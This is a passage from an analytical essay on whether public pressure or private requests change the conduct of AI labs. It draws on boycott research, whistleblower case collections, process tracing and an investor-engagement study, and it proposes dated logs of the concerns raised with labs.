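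Military customers don't always get what they want, however. OpenAI said it would renegotiate parts of its Pentagon deal after employees protested and users boycotted ChatGPT. Microsoft cut off a military unit, though that unit had no known way to threaten Microsoft's business with other customers.

### Specific demands and awkward documents

A specific demand gives a company something to agree to, but that is not enough. The letters from DeepMind staff and British lawmakers each contained three clear requests. Google granted none of the staff's requests and only part of one request from the lawmakers.

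Companies conceded more when published documents contradicted their executives. After Sam Altman said he did not know about the equity threat, Vox published papers with his signature on them. Reuters obtained Meta's own rulebook, and the Guardian had internal Microsoft files three months after the company had cleared itself. Nobody published a budget in the compute dispute, so OpenAI could continue to say it was keeping its promise. Google told its staff it was proud of its military work, so there was less for documents to expose.

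The documents can't fully explain the companies' concessions, because some concessions came first. Altman promised to protect vested equity four days before Vox published the signed papers, and Meta made its first change months before the rulebook came out. The documents probably did more to widen concessions than to start them. They also show critics exactly what to ask for, so their effect is hard to separate from that of a specific demand.

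### Angry staff and officials

Employees at Google and Microsoft protested for longer and more openly than OpenAI's staff did in May 2024, yet they won less. One difference is how many people the issue affected. Anyone at OpenAI who expected to leave one day would face the same exit papers, while about 5% of DeepMind's staff signed the 2024 letter and the signatories at Microsoft were roughly 1% of its workforce. Management could ignore or dismiss a small group of protesters more easily than it could reassure an entire staff worried about their savings.

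Officials had the most influence when they could force a company to act. Meta was about to face a jury, and Canadian ministers threatened OpenAI with new rules. The five senators who asked about OpenAI's compute and the 60 parliamentarians who wrote to Google could only make requests. But officials often applied pressure because of press reports.

### Research on boycotts

Brayden King, who studies management at Northwestern University, has examined far more disputes than the eight in the table. For *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008), he used five American newspapers' reports of boycotts against publicly traded companies between 1990 and 2005. Of 144 companies, 53 (37%) conceded, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*.

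Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received heavy press coverage, especially if their reputation had recently declined. An earlier fall in sales made no significant difference. King concluded that boycotts work mainly by threatening a company's reputation, and that they can succeed even if customers keep buying.

*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) analysed how boycotts affected share prices and press coverage. The sample was 133 boycotts of 177 companies, and about 25% of the boycotts won a concession, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). Share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after a boycott was announced and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage. Demonstrations and celebrity support brought more coverage but had no direct effect on share prices.

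A later study by King and two colleagues followed 300 randomly chosen large companies from 1993 to 2009. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) reports that companies gave in to about 22% of the 210 boycotts in that period.

All three rates are well below six in eight, but this is weak evidence that AI labs are easier to move. The eight cases are among the best-known disputes in the industry, and most began with leaked information rather than a boycott. The companies King studied were also mostly large and established. The link between press coverage and success may exist partly because reporters pay more attention to campaigns that already look likely to succeed.

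The emphasis on reputation does fit OpenAI's rapid retreat over its exit agreements. The company had been through a board crisis six months earlier and had just lost two safety leaders. Recruitment is a more plausible reason for the retreat than a falling share price, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in 2024. In Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*, King observes that a media spectacle can harm a company's culture and its ability to hire.

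Publicity also seems to be more effective when it reveals something new. *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs* (King and Soule, 2007) found that protests hurt share prices more when they revealed something unexpected about the company. The Guardian's report on Microsoft revealed something unexpected, while the leaked DeepMind letter concerned a contract already in the news.

OpenAI's compute pledge is harder to reconcile with the research. In the same week that Vox published its articles on OpenAI's exit agreements, Fortune reported that the company had refused its alignment researchers' requests for compute. Both stories received national coverage, but OpenAI rewrote its exit terms within days and never gave the researchers the compute it had promised. The company, its executives and its damaged reputation were the same in both cases, so reputation cannot explain the difference.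 Possible explanations are the cost of chips, the lack of published budgets and the closure of the team that wanted the compute.

Companies may also learn that attention passes. King told Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research that, with so many campaigns competing for attention, a company might do better to "wait it out". Google in effect waited out the attention to its Pentagon agreement, whether or not it planned to.

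### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. The threat of leaving can strengthen a complaint, but if those who care most leave first, the people who stay lose their best advocates. Most of Fortune's sources described this happening to OpenAI's superalignment team, whose trouble getting compute grew worse once Ilya Sutskever stopped coming to work.

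Hirschman also saw that leaving an organisation does not always end a person's interest in it. A researcher who believes a lab's AI could endanger everyone is still exposed to that danger after resigning, and so has reason to keep criticising the lab from outside. People also take the criticism seriously because the former employee knows the company, has given up a well-paid job and can no longer be fired.

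Under OpenAI's exit agreements, employees who left and then criticized the company could lose money. Releasing former staff from those agreements therefore settled a financial dispute and removed an obstacle to later complaints.

A resignation can attract great attention without winning a particular change. On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public concern in the following days, fuelled by calls for a slowdown from the chief executives of leading AI companies. Those calls make Coxon's own effect hard to isolate.

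### A broad statement against Anthropic

That autumn, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised a much broader criticism, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power", but it doesn't ask for any specific change the company could make.

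*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists CAIS's three main charges against Anthropic: that it presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage despite its warnings, that it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want to build AI as fast as possible. They would probably have struggled to agree on a remedy, which may be why the wording was broad.

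The statement came out the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, and more than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November. A photograph in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) shows that protesters also displayed messages outside the company's headquarters. The offering still raised more than $81 billion, a record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

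Anthropic is not known to have replied to the statement or changed anything because of it. The size of the offering is a poor measure of the statement's influence, because companies collect most orders for new shares before the final day. Less than three weeks have passed, so Anthropic may still respond. The signatories may also have wanted to influence investors, recruits and lawmakers more than Anthropic.

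Anthropic had responded to a narrower complaint in June. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company would tell people when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns. This change was specific and easy to make, and it left the security restrictions in place. The two episodes fit the idea that companies find it easier to correct a practice than to answer an attack on their whole strategy.

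### The costs of going public

Critics who go public may lose their access to a company, as Neel Nanda feared. METR's experience is more encouraging, since it repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reports and later received wider access, but it published under an agreement with the company. An employee who gives a confidential memo to a reporter has no such agreement, and managers may stop inviting that person to meetings without outsiders ever knowing.

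Publicity can also make companies more secretive. Google closed internal mailing lists after the Maven protests and dropped its promise of regular reports during the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody has shown that criticism caused either step, but critics can hold a company only to promises it has made, so a company that promises little or nothing is harder to pressure.

Speaking out can have serious consequences for individuals. Microsoft and OpenAI have both dismissed staff who had spoken out, but gave other reasons. Outsiders often cannot tell whether such dismissals are retaliation or ordinary discipline, and either may frighten colleagues into silence.

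Companies can also respond to criticism by publicizing their good works instead of making the change critics want. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, compared 221 boycotted companies with 221 others of similar size and reputation. They counted press releases about good works, such as charity or environmental projects, in the six months before and after each boycott began. The average rose from 2.4 to 3.4 at the boycotted companies and fell from 2.6 to 2.4 at the others. None of the later releases mentioned the boycott. Companies facing more press coverage increased these announcements more, so attention can lead to more public relations as well as real concessions.

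OpenAI's new safety committee in 2024 looks similar, at least to critics who had wanted compute for alignment research.

Symbolic steps sometimes grow into real ones. In the study of 300 companies, the share with a social responsibility committee rose from about 13% to 28% between 1993 and 2009, though some of the increase may reflect a wider business fashion. The companies that activists targeted most were also the most likely to take such steps. King told Kellogg Insight that these reforms create "a set of champions" inside the company who keep pressing for change. Anthropic's severance terms followed a similar path on a small scale, from a co-founder's forum reply to a written policy that staff can now cite in complaints.

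## How selection and timing bias the record

The eight cases are known because someone took them to the press, a court or a forum. They are a poor sample of the concerns people raise with AI labs, because outsiders never hear about many of those concerns.

When a lab quietly fixes a problem, the employee who raised it has little reason to announce it, and the company would rather not advertise the fault. If the lab refuses, the employee may go to a reporter, and the public then learns of the complaint and the refusal together. Employees can lose their jobs for going public, so they are most likely to do it when they have good documents and expect to win. Editors then choose the stories they think will interest readers and survive a lawyer's check.

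### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people privately raise 100 concerns with AI labs. The labs quietly fix 30 and refuse to fix the other 70. People then make 10 of those 70 public.

| What happens to the concern | Number | Known to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| The lab fixes it quietly | 30 | 2 |
| The lab refuses, and the person goes public | 10 | 10 |
| The lab refuses, and the person stays silent | 60 | 0 |

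An observer knows of 12 cases. In 2 of them private pressure worked, a success rate of 17%, although the true rate is 30%.

Suppose that 6 of the 10 public complaints lead to a change. From this 60% success rate, the observer may conclude that publicity works more than three times as well as a private request. But the 10 people who went public probably had the strongest evidence or the most embarrassing facts. The 60 who stayed silent may have had duller complaints, or complaints about something the lab would never give up. If publicity would have helped only 6 of those 60, its success rate across all 70 refusals would be 12 in 70, or about 17%.

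It would be just as wrong to conclude that private engagement works better than it looks. The observer in this example misses 28 successes, but also 60 failures. Different numbers could produce exactly the same visible record:

| Fixed privately | Refused | Successes known | Refusals known | Success rate the observer sees | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 2 | 10 | 17% | 5% |
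| 30 | 70 | 2 | 10 | 17% | 30% |
| 80 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 17% | 80% |

A lab that says it resolves most concerns privately may be telling the truth, but a lab that ignored nearly all of them could leave the same public record.

The example also leaves out concerns that nobody raises. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for the labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that some staff expect raising a concern internally to achieve nothing or to make their working lives harder. One insider found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. People who believe that private warnings are useless will give fewer of them, so their belief goes untested.

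### Lists of whistleblowers

Collections of whistleblower cases have the same problem. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, across 15 industries, at random from lists of notable whistleblowers. Random selection does not correct for bias in those lists. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only people whose reports had some effect, because unsuccessful reports often stay unpublished. The sample also favours famous people. Only 13% of the whistleblowers in it sought anonymity, probably because a named person makes a better news story.

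To partly correct for this, Beri and Baker compared each person's first report with their last. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, while more than 80% of the last ones went outside. This fits the complaint that internal channels fail and drive people to report outside. But someone whose first internal report worked would have had no reason to make another, and would probably not have become a notable whistleblower.

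For AI companies, the closest thing to a register is a set of case studies by AIWI, the non-profit that assessed OpenAI's whistleblowing policy. AIWI found more than 70 cases at AI and other technology companies and had published 22 by March 2026. Of the six with named whistleblowers, it writes that "100% of cases resulted in company impact". But it counts greater scrutiny from the public or regulators as impact, so being well known is almost enough for a case to qualify. In four of the six, it lists a change made by the company itself, such as Microsoft altering an AI image generator.

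The other 16 cases, in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, involve unnamed insiders whose stories came out between March 2025 and February 2026, mostly through the press. AIWI notes what each story led to, and only one entry, about Meta's rules on chatbots and children, clearly describes the company changing what the story had exposed. The others mostly list investigations, letters from politicians and bad publicity. One in 16 is not a fair success rate either, since some insiders had not asked for a change and some companies may have acted later. Still, the gap between the two groups shows how much publicity's apparent effect depends on who compiles the list and what they count.

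AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws, and warns that internal reporting may increase the risk of retaliation. That may be true, but the figure isn't enough to show it without knowing what share of all whistleblowers report internally. If that share is also over 90%, they would account for over 90% of retaliation cases even if everyone faced the same risk.

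### Judging causes in a single case

Even in a well-documented case, it can be hard to tell whether publicity caused the change. Political scientists often approach such questions through process tracing, a method for judging causes in single cases. The researcher works out what each explanation predicts, then looks for evidence that fits one better than the others. Collier (2011) sets out four tests in *Understanding Process Tracing*. The last column here applies them to the idea that publicity caused a company to change.

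| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | The company thanks people for their "feedback" |
| Hoop | Still possible, but unconfirmed | Eliminated | The company acted after it knew a story was coming |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat less plausible | An internal email orders the change because of the article |
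| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, with rivals eliminated | Eliminated | A complete record of the decision shows what prompted it |

Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly. In a 2019 addendum, he writes that rival explanations are sometimes compatible, so a news story and a lawsuit may both have contributed to the same decision.

Four questions help determine whether publicity caused an AI lab to change. The first is whether the change followed the publicity, which is necessary but not enough to show that publicity caused it. The timing should be measured from when the company learns that a story is coming, since Meta first restricted its chatbots after a newspaper's questions but before the article. The other questions are whether the change was already under way, whether the company gave a reason, and whether some other cause would have been enough by itself. A company's stated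 reason is usually weak evidence, but it is stronger when the admission is embarrassing.

How much the timing proves depends heavily on whether the company was already working on the change. In another invented example, a company changes a rule within a week of a news story. If the story caused the change, the chance of it coming that quickly might be 80%. If the company would have made the change anyway, at some random point in the year, the chance of it falling in that week is 1 in 52, or about 2%. The timing is then about 40 times as likely if the story caused the change as if it didn't. But if the company already planned to announce the change that month, the chance of a coincidence is about 1 in 4, and the timing is only about 3 times as likely if the story caused the change.

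News stories also tend to appear when a dispute is already reaching a crisis. A resignation or a lawsuit gives reporters new sources and a reason to publish, and may also push the company to act in the same week. Vox first reported on OpenAI's exit agreements, for example, days after two leaders of the company's safety team resigned.

### Three cases compared

The four questions have different answers for OpenAI's exit agreements, its criteria for reporting ChatGPT users to the police, and Microsoft's decision to cut off services to Unit 8200.

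| Question | OpenAI's exit agreements | OpenAI's police referral criteria | Microsoft and Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the change follow publicity? | Yes, within days | Probably not | Yes, after seven weeks |
| Was it already under way? | Possibly for the threat to equity, with no sign of it for the release of former staff | Yes, by OpenAI's account | No, Microsoft had recently cleared itself |
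| Did the company credit publicity? | No | No | Yes |
| Would another cause have been enough? | Possibly for the threat to equity, none known for the release | Yes, such as advice from outside experts | Possibly legal risk, though no document shows this |
| Most likely role of publicity | Main cause of the release, less clear for the threat to equity | None, if OpenAI's dates are right | Main cause, largely through new information |

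OpenAI's retreat, which people often describe as a single event, involved both releasing former staff and withdrawing the threat to their equity. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the company "backed down in the face of media coverage". That describes the release better than the withdrawal, since Jason Kwon said his team had noticed the equity threat before the coverage. A draft revision from April 2024 would be strong evidence for his account, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it because companies seldom publish drafts.

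A single date could settle the matter for the police referral criteria, but OpenAI has not given an exact one, which limits how reliable a hoop test can be.

Microsoft's thanks to the Guardian come closest to a smoking gun, though they fall short of one because they also suited the company.

### A study that counted the failures

Process tracing can improve the verdict only on cases that are already known. To capture the rest, someone has to start keeping records before they know how each case will end, as at least one large investor did. For *Active Ownership*, Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2012) obtained the files of an asset manager that wrote to companies in which it held shares, phoned them and met their senior managers to get them to improve their environmental, social and governance practices, which range from pollution to the way a board is run. Staff logged each contact and recorded a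 "milestone" when a company made an improvement.

The study covers 2,152 series of contacts with 613 US public companies between 1999 and 2009, each about one issue at one company. Of these, 382 ended in a milestone, a success rate of 18%. The data also include the 1,770 that did not. An advocate of quiet persuasion could cite hundreds of successes from this record, though a critic could cite many more failures.

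*Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015), a summary of the finished study, reported that 24% of requests about governance succeeded, compared with 13% of those about environmental and social issues. Companies were more likely to agree if they had a reputation to protect and the capacity to change, especially on environmental and social issues, where improvements tend to be costly. Requests also succeeded more often when other investors or interested groups joined in. In the study's 2012 version, fewer than 10% of requests about human rights succeeded.

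For the companies in the study, the median time from first contact to success was a year, and the average was nearly a year and a half. Concerns raised with AI labs have sometimes stayed private for much less time, such as the roughly two weeks before CNBC's story on OpenAI's share sales. If labs took as long as those companies, critics who went public after a few weeks would record failures before most successes had time to happen. Labs can move much faster, as OpenAI did when government testers found security flaws, but a complaint about policy or contracts may take longer to resolve than a software flaw.

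The 18% figure relies on the asset manager's judgment of its own success, and a milestone shows that a company changed, not that the manager's request caused the change. About a third of the milestones with known meeting dates came around the time of a shareholder meeting, where other investors had a say. The data stop in mid-2009, and the study counts cases still unfinished then as failures, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher. Anyone judging the AI disputes of autumn 2026 today would face the same problem with unfinished cases.

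The contacts were not all purely private, either. In 46.6% of cases, the company had been in the news in the previous week, although only some of that news concerned the issue in question. In one example, Greenpeace had already demanded that a technology company become greener before the asset manager approached it.

Investors are also in a different position from employees. This investor owned on average only 0.1% of each company, but it could vote at shareholder meetings and could not be fired for complaining. Earlier studies of activist pension and hedge funds, which were often more aggressive, found success rates of about 41% to 60%. The rate evidently depends on who is asking and what they want, so 18% should not be read as an estimate of how often AI labs grant private requests. The method of counting would apply to AI labs much better than the rate itself.

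### What a log for AI labs would need

A comparable log for AI labs would need an entry for every concern, written when someone raises it. Each entry would give the date, the change requested, who received the request, how the company answered and what it later did. An independent body could hold the log and release it after a fixed delay of, say, three years, with names and trade secrets removed. The delay would let people raise concerns privately without turning each request into a public threat. Every entry would have to be released, because letting people choose which ones to release would reproduce the bias the log was meant to remove.

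An employee acting alone could do part of this with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The employee would publish the code immediately and the document later. Anyone could then check that the two match, which would prove that the warning existed on the earlier date, though not that the company received it. But the employee could publish codes for 20 warnings and later reveal only the one that proved right, so readers would also need to know how many other codes the employee had published. Confidentiality agreements might also prevent the employee from ever releasing the document.

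### What exists now

No whistleblower body, law or public tracker is known to provide such a log. AIWI's case studies draw on information that is already public, so they have the bias described above. The government office for AI whistleblowers that Beri and Baker want could count unsuccessful tips as well as successful ones, but it would miss concerns that employees took only to their managers.

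The closest legal requirement is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the AI transparency law that probably led Google to publish its safety reports sooner. It requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious safety concerns. The company must give whoever files a report monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. A company that follows these rules will build up much of the dated record that outsiders lack, including its refusals, but the law does not require it to publish that record, even years later.

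From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised totals for the employee reports the office has reviewed. The annual report could provide the first official count of such concerns, but it will cover only those that reached the attorney general, and the law does not require it to include how the companies responded. The employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

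Few of the disputes in the eight cases would appear in these records. The law's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The concern must also involve a breach of the law or a danger of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Concerns about severance terms or romantic chatbots would not normally qualify. Many objections to Pentagon contracts would not either, because the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A complaint about a safety report as late as Google's could qualify, because such a delay would now break the law.

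AIWI's *Publications* lists a July 2026 analysis of a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with suggested amendments. The bill had still not become law in August, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen it.

AI companies could publish figures on whistleblowing reports without waiting for a law. In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign asking them to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* describes a further step, regularly publishing how many reports a company receives and resolves. One unnamed company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information. AIWI compared six companies and found that only one had published its policy and none had published outcomes. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that OpenAI had not committed to releasing outcome statistics and that it was unclear whether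 Anthropic would. Anthropic then published its policy, but AIWI noted that four of the six still had not. Many companies in other industries already publish outcome statistics, according to *Call on AI Companies*, so the practice is evidently feasible.

Such figures would be useful only if companies defined their terms. A company could report 40 concerns as "resolved" whether it had made changes in response or refused them all. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a safety concern can end with a finding that the right people have already made the decision, and the company could presumably count that as a resolution. Separate totals for changes made, requests refused and cases still open would be much closer to what the asset manager kept.
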